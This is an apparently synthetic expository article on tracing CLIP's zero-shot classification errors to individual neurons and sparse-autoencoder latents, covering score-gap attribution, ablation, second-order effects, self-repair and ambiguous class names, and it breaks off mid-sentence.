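# Tracing zero-shot classification errors in vision-language models to neurons

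## Zero-shot classification and a neuron's share in an error

A vision-language encoder is a neural network that maps images and texts into a common space, where a single number measures how well an image matches a phrase. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. A user can turn CLIP into an image classifier by listing class names and having a program pick the name that best fits each image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of those classes. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have tried to trace the classifier's mistakes to particular units of the image encoder. This takes some arithmetic, because a unit can contribute a lot to CLIP's scores for an image without contributing to the mistake.

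### From an image to a class name

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a piece of text. A linear projection at the end of each half brings both lists to the same length, which makes them vectors in a shared space. These vectors are the embeddings. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the task was to pick out, among all possible pairings of an image with a text, the ones that had really occurred. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the false ones. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: scale both to length one, multiply them entry by entry and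 add up the products.)

Zero-shot classification reuses this ability. Suppose the classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that serves as a standard test. The program puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder produces one embedding per class. Write $t_k$ for the embedding of class $k$, scaled to length one, and $z$ for the embedding of the image. The score of class $k$ is then

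$$s_k = \frac{z \cdot t_k}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. CLIP also multiplies the scores by a constant and converts them into probabilities, but neither step changes which class comes first. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is an ordinary linear classifier without a bias term, except that its weights come out of the text encoder. Once somebody has settled on the class names, the weights stay the same for every image, and only $z$ varies.

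The score gap is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The model misclassifies an image when this gap is positive.

### Neurons and other units

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets (convolutional networks) and three Vision Transformers as image encoders. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and adds one extra position, the class token, whose final state summarizes the whole image. The patches and the token pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which transforms each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

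A neuron is one channel of a network layer, usually after the non-linearity of an MLP block. Its activation is a number that is high for some images and low or zero for others. Researchers can write a neuron label, a text description of what the neuron responds to or contributes, by looking at the images with high activations. One label is not always enough, because a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as traffic lights and strawberries.

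A shared neuron is one that serves two or more classes, datasets or tasks. A neuron for stripes may raise the scores of both zebra and tiger, so it is shared between classes even though it responds to only one concept. The same neuron may be active on both ImageNet and a collection of drawings (shared between datasets), or help both to classify images and to outline the objects in them (shared between tasks). Evidence that a neuron is shared in one of these senses does not show that it is shared in the others.

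Some studies use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons because of polysemanticity. An SAE is a second network, trained after the encoder, that reconstructs the encoder's activations from a few active features, called SAE latents, out of a large set. A latent can also be labeled, but it is not a neuron of the encoder, and the reconstruction usually loses part of the original activations.

### Dividing the score gap among units

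Since the blocks of a Vision Transformer add up, so does the embedding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, a 2023 paper on CLIP's Vision Transformers, splits the embedding into direct contributions of the individual layers and finds that the last few attention layers have most of the direct effects. The same bookkeeping works for smaller pieces:

$$z = b + \sum_u c_u$$

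Here $c_u$ is the vector that unit $u$ contributes on this image, and $b$ is the part that does not depend on any listed unit. For a neuron, $c_u$ is its activation times a fixed direction determined by the neuron's outgoing weights and the final projection. The formula also applies to an SAE latent at the end of the encoder, with its own direction, provided that $b$ includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

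Put the sum into the formula for the score and every class's score becomes a sum as well. The piece that belongs to unit $u$ and class $k$ is $c_u \cdot t_k / \lVert z \rVert$. That is an attribution score, an estimate of how much one unit contributes to one output score. Now subtract the correct class $c$ from the wrong class $w$. The unit's share of the score gap is

$$g_u = \frac{c_u \cdot (t_w - t_c)}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

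A unit with a positive share raises the wrong class's score relative to the right class's, and a unit with a negative share lowers it. The shares and the small constant from $b$ add up exactly to the gap.

An invented case shows what difference the subtraction makes. CLIP gives the wrong class 0.27 and the right class 0.26. Neuron A adds 0.018 to the first score and 0.004 to the second, so its share of the gap is 0.014. Neuron B adds 0.03 to both. Take out each of them in turn, with the embedding's length held fixed:

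| | Wrong class | Right class | Score gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full encoder | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.010 | wrong |
| Without neuron A | 0.252 | 0.256 | −0.004 | right |
| Without neuron B | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.010 | wrong |

Neuron B contributes more than neuron A to both scores. Ranking neurons by their contribution to the wrong class would put B first, even though B does not contribute to the error.

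Removing a neuron changes the length of $z$, but holding the length fixed doesn't affect the sign of the gap, only its size, because the length divides every class's score equally. The layer normalisation that CLIP's Vision Transformers apply just before the projection is a bigger complication, because it rescales the sum and then adds a constant. The derivation still holds if we treat the scale as fixed for the image.

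### What removal shows

Taking out a unit in this way is called ablation. A researcher replaces the unit's activation or contribution with zero, or with its average over many images, to see what changes. The two methods can give different results. Suppose neuron A adds, on average, 0.010 to the wrong class's score and 0.003 to the right one's. Replacing its contribution with that average gives scores of 0.262 for the wrong class and 0.259 for the right one, so the answer stays wrong. Zero-ablation measures everything the neuron adds, including what it adds to every image, while mean-ablation measures only how its contribution to this image differs from the average. The appropriate method depends on whether the researcher wants to explain a general bias towards some class or the error on this particular image.

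*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, splits the image embedding of CLIP's ResNets into contributions from pairs of a neuron and an attention head (one of the parallel units of the attention layer at the end of those encoders). Keeping only 20% of these contributions and replacing the rest with their averages (mean ablation) lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only about 5%. This result measures accuracy over the whole dataset, so it doesn't identify which contributions produce the errors.

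Correcting an error by removing a neuron does not single out that neuron as the cause. A gap of 0.01 can remain after positive shares totaling 0.31 are offset by negative shares totaling 0.30. Several neurons may then each have a share larger than the gap, and removing any one of them corrects the classification. Removal can also replace one error with another. If a third class had a score of 0.258, to which neuron A added nothing, removing A would put that class ahead of the right class at 0.256. Some errors also occur because a neuron is inactive when it should be active, and setting it to zero changes nothing because its value is already zero.

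The shares above cover only the direct path from a unit to the embedding. A neuron in a middle layer also alters what later layers compute, and *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) covers one of these indirect routes, through the later attention layers. A full ablation, in which the researcher reruns the rest of the network, includes all the routes but needs a separate run for every unit, so some studies use attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of the same change. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drives the model's output, so a neuron with an accurate label can still be a poor explanation of an error.

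### Which errors there are to explain

An early count comes from Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*. The CLIP model they tested put the correct ImageNet class first for 64.2% of the images and among its five highest-scoring classes for 89.4%. In between lie 12,605 images, 25.2% of the test set, whose correct class was in the top five but not first. That is about seven in ten of all the model's errors. The numbers are history by now and belong to one early model, but the pattern was not peculiar to it: the best model of Radford and colleagues had 76.2% and 95%, which makes the proportion nearer to eight in ten. For most of these errors, then, the right class was a close competitor in rank, and comparing it with the winner is a sensible way to proceed. (Rank is not the same as a small gap, and the percentages give no gap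 sizes.)

Ge and colleagues went through the 12,605 images and traced many of the failures to the class names. CLIP assigned 96% of the images in ImageNet's "tusker" class to other elephant classes such as "Asian elephant". The name "tusker" does not contain the word "elephant", and adding it fixed such errors. The name "balloon" was too general, so CLIP classified hot-air balloons as airships. Other names followed inconsistent conventions. For example, "metal nail" includes the material but "screw" does not, and CLIP classified 91% of the screw images as "metal nail". Some of the remaining cases were not really model errors, since many ImageNet photographs show more than one of the classes but have only one label.

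These errors are hard to trace to the image encoder alone, because the share $g_u$ contains the difference $t_w - t_c$, which comes from the text encoder. Renaming the class "tusker" changes the share of every neuron in the image encoder without changing any neuron's activation. Ge and colleagues added broader and narrower terms to the class names for images on which CLIP's answer was unstable, meaning that it changed with the prompt template or when they flipped the image left to right. Accuracy on these images rose from 21.58% to 38.71%, and accuracy on all of ImageNet rose by 3.6 percentage points, without any change to either encoder. They also found that the class "fig" had the highest average similarity to ImageNet images of all 1,000 classes, and guessed that the reason is the abbreviation "fig." for "figure" in captions. Mean-ablation hides this kind of constant advantage for a class.

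CLIP is also often suspected of relying on the background, for instance of recognising a water bird by the water. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) measured how often this leads to errors, using image regions rather than neurons as their units. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), groups image patches with similar embeddings into about seven clusters, blocks attention from the class token to one cluster at a time, and records how far the similarity to a class name drops. These drops form a heatmap. An error counted as background-driven if the heatmap for the predicted class overlapped mainly with the background, and as foreground-driven otherwise. GroundedSAM, a segmentation program, supplied the object outlines. For the foreground-driven errors, the language model GPT-4o then judged from the two class names alone whether the classes look alike.

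Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to CounterAnimal, a benchmark of animal photographs with an "easy" set and a "hard" set, which is meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attribute 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set to the background. Across both sets, they attribute 60.4% of errors to confusion between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah. On ImageNet, they attribute 9.1% of errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between similar classes.

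These are percentages of the errors, not of all images, since 60.4% is more than the proportion of images that CLIP got wrong in either set. A poster by Agarwal and colleagues likewise calls the background-driven cases a small fraction of prediction failures. Background-driven errors make up about 2.0% of all images in the easy set and 3.4% in the hard set. Their frequency therefore rises by more than half when the background is unusual, even though their share of the errors hardly changes. The increase accounts for only about a tenth of the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

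It is also unclear whether the figure for similar classes is a share of all errors or only of foreground-driven errors. The main paper's wording suggests all errors, but in a workshop version Agarwal and colleagues define it as a share of foreground-driven errors. Under the workshop definition, similar classes account for about 56% of all CounterAnimal errors and 42% of all ImageNet errors. Under either definition, they account for more than half of the errors on CounterAnimal and less than half on ImageNet.

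The method may find too few background errors, because of the same problem as with neuron B. The heatmap shows which regions raise the predicted class's score, but not which regions raise it above the correct class's score. Suppose an image of a bird on water scores 0.27 for the wrong species and 0.26 for the right one. The bird contributes 0.23 to the wrong species and 0.24 to the right one, and the water contributes 0.04 and 0.02. The bird has about 85% of the importance in the heatmap, so the error would most likely count as foreground-driven, and as a confusion of similar classes if the two species look alike. Yet without the water's contribution, the right species would have scored higher. How often this happens in CounterAnimal is unknown, but heatmaps of the difference between the two scores would show it.

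The low share of background errors also depends on the photographs. For their benchmark, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 artificial backgrounds, and the share of errors driven by the background rose to 15.6% for the same type of encoder. When they also made the objects smaller, that share reached 33.9%, while similar classes accounted for 23.7% of errors.

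## Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts

The neurons of CLIP's Vision Transformers contribute very little to the embedding directly, so their direct shares of the score gap help little in tracing errors. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* showed this by replacing the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages over ImageNet. Zero-shot accuracy fell only from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smallest of three encoders and from 77.95% to 76.30% in the largest. If neurons matter for classification, most of their influence must pass through later layers.

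*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) describes neurons whose effect points towards several concepts with no obvious connection. It then uses these overlaps to predict which added objects would make CLIP misclassify a picture.

### Direct, indirect and second-order effects

A neuron in an MLP block adds to the residual stream at the class token and every patch. Its direct effect is the part of this contribution that stays in the residual stream until the final projection. Since the embedding comes from the class token alone, a neuron that is active only on the patches has no direct effect.

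To measure the indirect effect, Gandelsman and colleagues replace the neuron's activation at each position with its average for that position, rerun the remaining layers and record how the embedding changes. This change also includes the direct path, so the name is a little misleading. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the total effect and uses "indirect effect" only for everything outside the direct path. In CLIP the two quantities hardly differ, because the direct effects of neurons are nearly constant from image to image.

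The second-order effect covers only one kind of indirect path from a neuron to the embedding. The neuron adds its contribution to the residual stream, a later attention layer moves that contribution to the class token, and it then goes directly to the embedding. Activity on image patches can affect the classification through this path. For example, a neuron might be active on a patch that shows a wheel, and an attention head two layers later might give that patch a high weight and copy the neuron's contribution to the class token.

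### Deriving the formula

Take neuron $n$ in layer $l$. Its activation at position $i$ is $p_i$, where position 0 is the class token and the other positions are the patches. Its output weights form a vector $w_n$. At position $i$ the neuron therefore adds

$$e_i = p_i\, w_n$$

to the residual stream.

Now consider head $h$ in a later attention layer $l'$. For the class token, the head computes one attention weight $a_i^{l',h}$ per position, and these weights sum to one. It also has a fixed value-output matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, which determines what the head copies from a position and in what form it adds this to the class token. If $y_i$ is the content of the residual stream at position $i$, the layer adds

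$$\sum_h \sum_i a_i^{l',h}\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, y_i$$

to the class token. The neuron's contribution $e_i$ is one of the terms that make up $y_i$. With the attention weights held fixed, the expression is linear, so the neuron's part of it is the same expression with $e_i$ in place of $y_i$. Finally, the projection matrix $P$ takes the result into the space that images and texts share. Summing over positions, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect on image $I$:

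$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\ \sum_h\ \sum_i \left(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w_n\right)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. If the neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch with attention weight 0.3, that patch counts 0.6. An activation of 2 on a patch that no later head attends to counts nothing. The second bracket is a vector that depends only on the trained weights, and there is one for every later head. (A 2025 study of CLIP's ResNets keeps these pairs of a neuron and a head apart instead of adding them up.)

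The formula leaves out several of a neuron's effects, including those on later MLP blocks and on the queries and keys from which later layers compute their attention weights. Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse the effects on queries and keys, or how neurons influence one another. They hold the scale of each layer normalisation fixed, as in the derivation for direct effects, and divide its additive constant equally among the neurons. This equal division is arbitrary but matters little, because constants cancel in mean-ablation.

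Second-order effects subdivide the direct contributions of the attention layers. A late attention head's share of the score gap already includes everything that earlier neurons contribute through that head, so adding the neurons' shares to it would count those contributions twice. The earlier formula still applies, so a neuron's second-order share of the gap between a wrong class $w$ and the correct class $c$ is $\phi_n(I)\cdot(t_w-t_c)/\lVert z\rVert$.

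### Late, rare and close to one direction

Gandelsman and colleagues ran their main experiments on ViT-B/32, a twelve-layer CLIP encoder from OpenAI. They computed each neuron's average second-order effect over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. They then replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with these averages and measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, 9 to 11. This makes sense if those attention layers carry the neurons' output to the class token. In the larger ViT-L/14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

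The effects are also rare. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues sorted the images by the length of the vector $\phi_n(I)$. Replacing the short vectors with the average hardly changed accuracy, but replacing only the 100 longest lowered it considerably. They estimate that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. In a few example photographs, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9 had an effect above the 98th percentile.

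This makes a particular error easier to explain, since it leaves a few dozen candidate neurons per layer instead of thousands. However, length is a crude criterion, because a neuron with a long $\phi_n$ may still contribute nothing to the gap.

The third finding makes the neurons describable. In principle, $\phi_n$ could point in a different direction for every image, depending on which heads attend to which patches. In practice it stays close to a single line. Gandelsman and colleagues took the images with the longest vectors, computed the first principal component $r_n$ (the direction along which these vectors vary most) and approximated

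$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

where $x_n(I)$ is a number for the image and $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect. When they used this approximation for all neurons in a layer, accuracy barely fell.

For layer 9 they compared second-order with indirect effects:

| Effects replaced with their averages | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effects of all neurons in layer 9 | 52.3% | 11.0% |
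| Second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The first component captures less than half of the variance in the second-order effects, though this is much more than it captures for the indirect effects. The missing part may not favour any particular class, or it may average out over the many neurons in the layer. Accuracy over the whole dataset is a good test of whether the approximation works overall, but on a single image with a gap of 0.01, the missing part could determine the prediction.

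Removing the second-order effects lowers accuracy far more than removing the indirect effects. This is surprising because removing the indirect effects cuts every route from the neurons to the output, while removing the second-order effects cuts only the routes through attention. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later parts of a network that compensates for the removal of an earlier part. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer with its output on unrelated prompts and recorded how much each later layer then contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. In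 the middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads as well, on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the output score minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the later parts of the network have restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

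Redundancy is a different problem that can also make ablation understate a neuron's role. On the project page of *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman and colleagues write that many neurons encode the same concept, so ablating them one by one reveals little. Nothing has to react to the ablation, because the other neurons were already contributing. Redundancy within layer 9 cannot explain the difference between 52.3% and 29.6%, though, since both experiments removed the effects of all its neurons at once.

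Self-repair can explain why the indirect and second-order experiments give different results. In the indirect experiment, the later layers run again on the altered residual stream and can compensate for the change. In the second-order experiment, the researchers only change terms in a sum that has already been computed, so the later layers do not run again.

But the same difference could arise without any reaction to the ablation. Suppose that a neuron adds 0.03 to the correct class's score through attention, and that a later MLP block subtracts 0.02 whenever the neuron is active. Removing only the attention route then lowers the score by 0.03, while removing the neuron altogether lowers it by 0.01. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like self-repair in language models is this kind of opposition, which is present before anything is ablated.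 They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They reduced and then reversed the signal in one or two important neurons in steps, rather than deleting it, and measured the contributions of later units at each step. If a unit were a backup that switches on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution changed linearly, and 52 of these units worked against the signal even in the intact model.

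In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of opposition between whole layers. In five of the seven language model families they studied, each layer partly reverses what the previous one has just added, again without any ablation. They also cite work on Vision Transformers in which the layers' contributions pointed in similar directions, so it is far from certain that CLIP behaves the same way.

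Which of these two accounts is right matters for tracing errors. If a later block cancels two thirds of a neuron's contribution on every run, the second-order effect overstates the neuron's role in CLIP's actual mistakes. If the compensation appears only after an ablation, the second-order effect is the better measure and the ablation result is misleading. The figures for layer 9 are compatible with both accounts.

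Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to the final layer normalisation, which divides by a measure of the residual stream's length. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so whatever remains gets scaled up. Ahmad and colleagues put this part at no more than 4.5% in the cases they checked. The rescaling should hardly matter for a zero-shot classifier because, apart from the effect of the added constant, it doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

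The figure of 29.6% may also be low because replacing the second-order effects moves the embedding further than replacing the indirect effects does, and any large enough disturbance lowers accuracy. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for size when ablating whole blocks of ordinary image classifiers. They repeated each mean-ablation with the channels of the change shuffled, so that the change had the same size and entered at the same place but no longer matched what the block had computed. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another type of layer, the shuffled change lowered accuracy about as much as the real one. In DeiT-Small, a plain Vision Transformer and so the closest of their models to CLIP's image encoder, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled ones.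 A shuffled control for layer 9 would show how much of the drop comes from what its neurons compute.

Kousar and Zia also give a reason not to treat the layer-9 results as a sum of small effects. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type did between 3.7 and 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Blocks are much larger than neurons, but if neurons behave similarly, dividing the damage from removing a whole layer by its number of neurons would not give the effect of removing one.

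### From a direction to a list of texts

The direction $r_n$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore look for a few texts whose embeddings add up to it:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the embedding of text $j$, and all but $m$ of the coefficients $\gamma_j$ are zero. A positive coefficient means that the neuron's direction points towards the text, and a negative one means that it points away. Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts from a large pool. It finds the text that fits the direction best, subtracts the fitted part, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has $m$ texts, refitting all the coefficients at each step. One pool contained the 30,000 most common English words. Another contained about 28,000 image descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote for the ImageNet classes after being told not to mention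 the class names.

Neuron 2914 in layer 9 is a good example. Its top four words from the word pool are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", all with positive coefficients. From the pool of descriptions, the method selected a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand, and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues cite the yacht and the cabriolet as evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. One could object that limousines, yachts and pinstripes are all associated with wealth, although the Bullmastiff is harder to explain this way.

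The algorithm produces a list like this for any vector, even a random one, so a mixed list does not prove that the neuron responds to unrelated concepts. One check replaced each neuron's direction with the sum of its texts. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. This shows that the long lists preserve the information needed for classification, but the four texts in the paper's table are only the start of such a list.

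The texts describe what a neuron adds to the embedding, which may not be what activates it. As a second check, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore collected the ten images with the largest second-order effects for each of several neurons and found that the texts matched the objects in them. A larger set of top images began to show concepts that the first four texts had missed. This is direct evidence of polysemy, though the check covered only a few neurons and the images were judged by eye.

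One result seems to conflict with the claim of redundancy, which is that many neurons encode each concept. When Gandelsman and colleagues combined the word lists of all strongly active neurons to describe an image, the top word came from the lists of only one or two neurons, whereas redundancy would lead us to expect it in many. Perhaps the other neurons' lists contain synonyms, since the pool of 30,000 words includes plenty.

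### Making images that should fool CLIP

A more demanding test is to predict errors. If a neuron's direction points towards both "elephant" and "dog", then adding an elephant to a picture of a cat should push CLIP's answer towards "dog". For this to cause an error, the elephant has to activate the neuron, the neuron has to raise the score for "dog" relative to "cat", and the effect has to be strong enough to change the answer.

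Gandelsman and colleagues turned this into an automatic procedure for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten classes such as dog, deer, ship and truck. For a correct class $c$ and a wrong class $w$, they computed $v = t_w - t_c$, the same difference that appears in every unit's share of the score gap. They selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest product $r_n\cdot v$, positive or negative. Then they gave each word in the pool a score:

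$$\text{score}_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,(r_n\cdot v)$$

As an invented example, say one neuron has a product of 0.2 with $v$ and a coefficient of 0.3 for "elephant", which adds 0.06 to the word's score. A second neuron with a product of −0.1 and the same coefficient takes away 0.03. The word ends up with 0.03. (A word also gains when both factors are negative. In that case the neuron favours the correct class and points away from the word, and it is less clear why showing the object should help to fool CLIP.)

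After filtering out synonyms of the wrong class, the researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to LLaMA 3, a language model. It wrote 50 short image descriptions, which were required to name the correct class, leave out the wrong one and include as many of the words as possible. The researchers picked ten descriptions at random and used DeepFloyd IF, an image generator, to make ten pictures from each. They repeated the whole process three times per pair of classes and manually removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one. CLIP then chose between the two class names for each remaining picture.

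There were three controls. The first used 100 random neurons in place of the selected ones. The second derived the words from the neurons' indirect effects, and the third dispensed with neurons and took the words whose text embeddings were most similar to $v$. For four pairs, this is how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP on average:

| Correct class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
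|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

For a fifth pair, horse → automobile, second-order effects fooled CLIP 5.3 times out of 100.

The prediction did better than chance. CLIP almost never misclassified pictures full of objects from random neurons, so clutter alone does not explain the errors. Indirect effects, taken from the same encoder and put through the same text decomposition, did much worse, which supports using second-order effects to describe neurons. For bird → frog, second-order effects and similar words differed by three pictures, which could easily be chance, since there were only three runs and the standard deviations were 4.5 and 2.9 respectively. The result for dog → deer, 22.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, is much more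 reliable.

Still, only about one in ten of the pictures fooled CLIP, on average over the five pairs. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest one reason is that neurons can interfere with each other, so a neuron that points towards "dog" may stay inactive when another already points towards "frog".

### Did the named neurons cause the errors?

The experiment tests a group of 100 neurons and a list of 25 words, so it can't show which neuron in the group, or which pairing of a neuron with an object, was responsible. A picture of a dog might contain six of the listed objects, and the one that changed the model's answer could have acted through a neuron outside the group.

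Gandelsman and colleagues' heatmaps of some successful pictures show that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer and the object of the correct class contributed least. The heatmaps locate this influence in the image, but many neurons respond to the same region.

To connect an error to the neurons, one would first have to check that they were active on the images CLIP misclassified and inactive on similar images it classified correctly. The next step would be to remove them. The easy way is to subtract their second-order effects from the score gap and see whether its sign changes, but this uses the same formula that selected the neurons, so it cannot show whether paths the formula omits matter. Rerunning the encoder with the neurons ablated would be an independent test, although later layers might compensate and preserve the wrong answer even if the neurons had produced it.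 Removing all 100 together would account for redundancy among them, and removing 100 others with equally large effects would provide a control.

The words may also succeed for another reason. CLIP learned from captions which things tend to appear together, and the words could reflect such associations anywhere in the encoder, without any neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. For instance, a deer is more likely than a dog to appear in a picture of a forest clearing. The control with similar words provides some evidence against this explanation, but the words closest to $v$ may be near-synonyms of the wrong class or things that are hard to draw, which would make the control fairly weak. A better control would use words from captions that often mention the wrong class.

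The evidence suggests that the descriptions are a better guide than the controls to what misleads CLIP. It is much weaker evidence that a particular neuron produced a particular error.

### Errors on ordinary photographs

The generated pictures are unusual by design. The researchers told the language model to fill the descriptions with words chosen to mislead CLIP, and few photographs show a ship next to such a collection of objects. The control with random neurons may better indicate how often arbitrary extra objects cause errors. Its pictures fooled CLIP between 0 and 1.3% of the time.

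Giving CLIP only two names to choose from also affects the kind of error it makes. If a picture contains a cat and an elephant and the choice is between "cat" and "dog", the elephant can affect the result only by favoring one of those two names. A longer list of classes would include "elephant", and CLIP might well choose it. That would still be an error if the image is labeled "cat", but the error would be about which object to name and wouldn't require a polysemantic neuron.

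The choice of pairs also matters. Ships and trucks look little alike, but Agarwal and colleagues found with their heatmaps that a large share of CLIP's errors on ordinary benchmarks are confusions between similar classes. A neuron for spotted fur that slightly favours the wrong animal would be enough to make CLIP confuse a jaguar with a cheetah, even without a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

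Polysemantic neurons may still account for some mistakes in which the wrong class resembles nothing in the picture. Existing methods can test this by calculating, for each misclassified ImageNet photograph, every neuron's second-order share of the gap in score between the winning class and the correct one. If polysemy causes the error, the neurons with the largest shares should be active on some other object in the photograph, and their top images should include both that kind of object and the wrong class. The list of neurons to inspect would be short because each neuron matters for so few images. Gandelsman and colleagues show generated pictures in which CLIP confuses a stop sign with a yield sign. Street scenes would be a good place to start, since real traffic signs appear among many other objects.

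## Ambiguous class names and unexpected image features

"Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and a zero-shot classifier is given only the word. A photograph of a building site may therefore score highly for a class meant to contain birds. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) looked for the units in CLIP's image encoders that produce such scores. These units are latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), not neurons. The SAE extracts 30,000 latents from the class token after the last transformer block, with 64 active at a time.

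Only a layer normalisation and the final projection come after this point, so removing a latent avoids the problem with middle-layer neurons, where later layers could compensate for the removal. However, a researcher can't tell from the latents where in the encoder a feature arose or which neurons compute it.

### Latents and their labels

The autoencoder rewrites the state $x$ of the class token as

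$$x = \sum_j a_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its direction (a vector of length one), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Dreyer and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet's training images, one for each encoder. The autoencoder keeps the 64 largest activations and sets all the others to zero.

To label a latent, they collect the images that activate it most, embed them with a separate CLIP model called MobileCLIP-S2, and average the embeddings. Call the average $\bar e_j$. Each candidate label $\ell$ has a text embedding $t_\ell$ from the same model, and its fit is

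$$f_j(\ell) = \cos(\bar e_j, t_\ell) - \cos(\bar e_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The label with the best fit wins. The subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one wins. It only supplies a zero point: a negative fit means that the images match an empty prompt better than they match the label.

For ViT-L/14, 17,455 latents were active often enough to analyse. Labelling them with class names from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, produced 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the encoder's principal components. Most latents were hard to interpret because their top images did not look much alike. But the more strongly a latent responded to its top images, the more alike those images tended to look (correlation 0.75), so the latents most likely to matter are also easier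 to describe.

Some latents had high activations but fitted none of the names well. Their images showed clip art, scenes from computer games, watermarks, captions or car logos. Researchers would probably not have thought to look for these concepts, which is a good reason to start from the latents. This part of the study doesn't show whether they affect CLIP's answers, because Dreyer and colleagues used activation as a stand-in for relevance.

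The labels that are supposed to help with this ambiguity can be ambiguous too. MobileCLIP-S2 may well label a latent for building machinery "crane", and a reader who compares that label with the bird class "crane" will not notice the mistake. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language may affect the labelling model. In such cases, the reader can find the mistake only by looking at the images.

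### Attribution and the Logit Lens

A label describes what activates a latent but doesn't show how the latent affects a score. The Logit Lens, a technique from research on language models, gives a quick estimate of this effect. It passes the direction $d_j$ on its own through the final normalisation and projection, then scales the result to length one to give $q_j$. The Logit Lens score for class $k$ is $q_j \cdot t_k$. This score is the same for every image, including images on which the latent is inactive.

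Dreyer and colleagues wanted a number for each image, so they adapted attribution patching, which also comes from language models. This gradient-based approximation to ablation covers all units with one forward and one backward pass. With zero as the replacement value, the attribution of latent $j$ for class $k$ is

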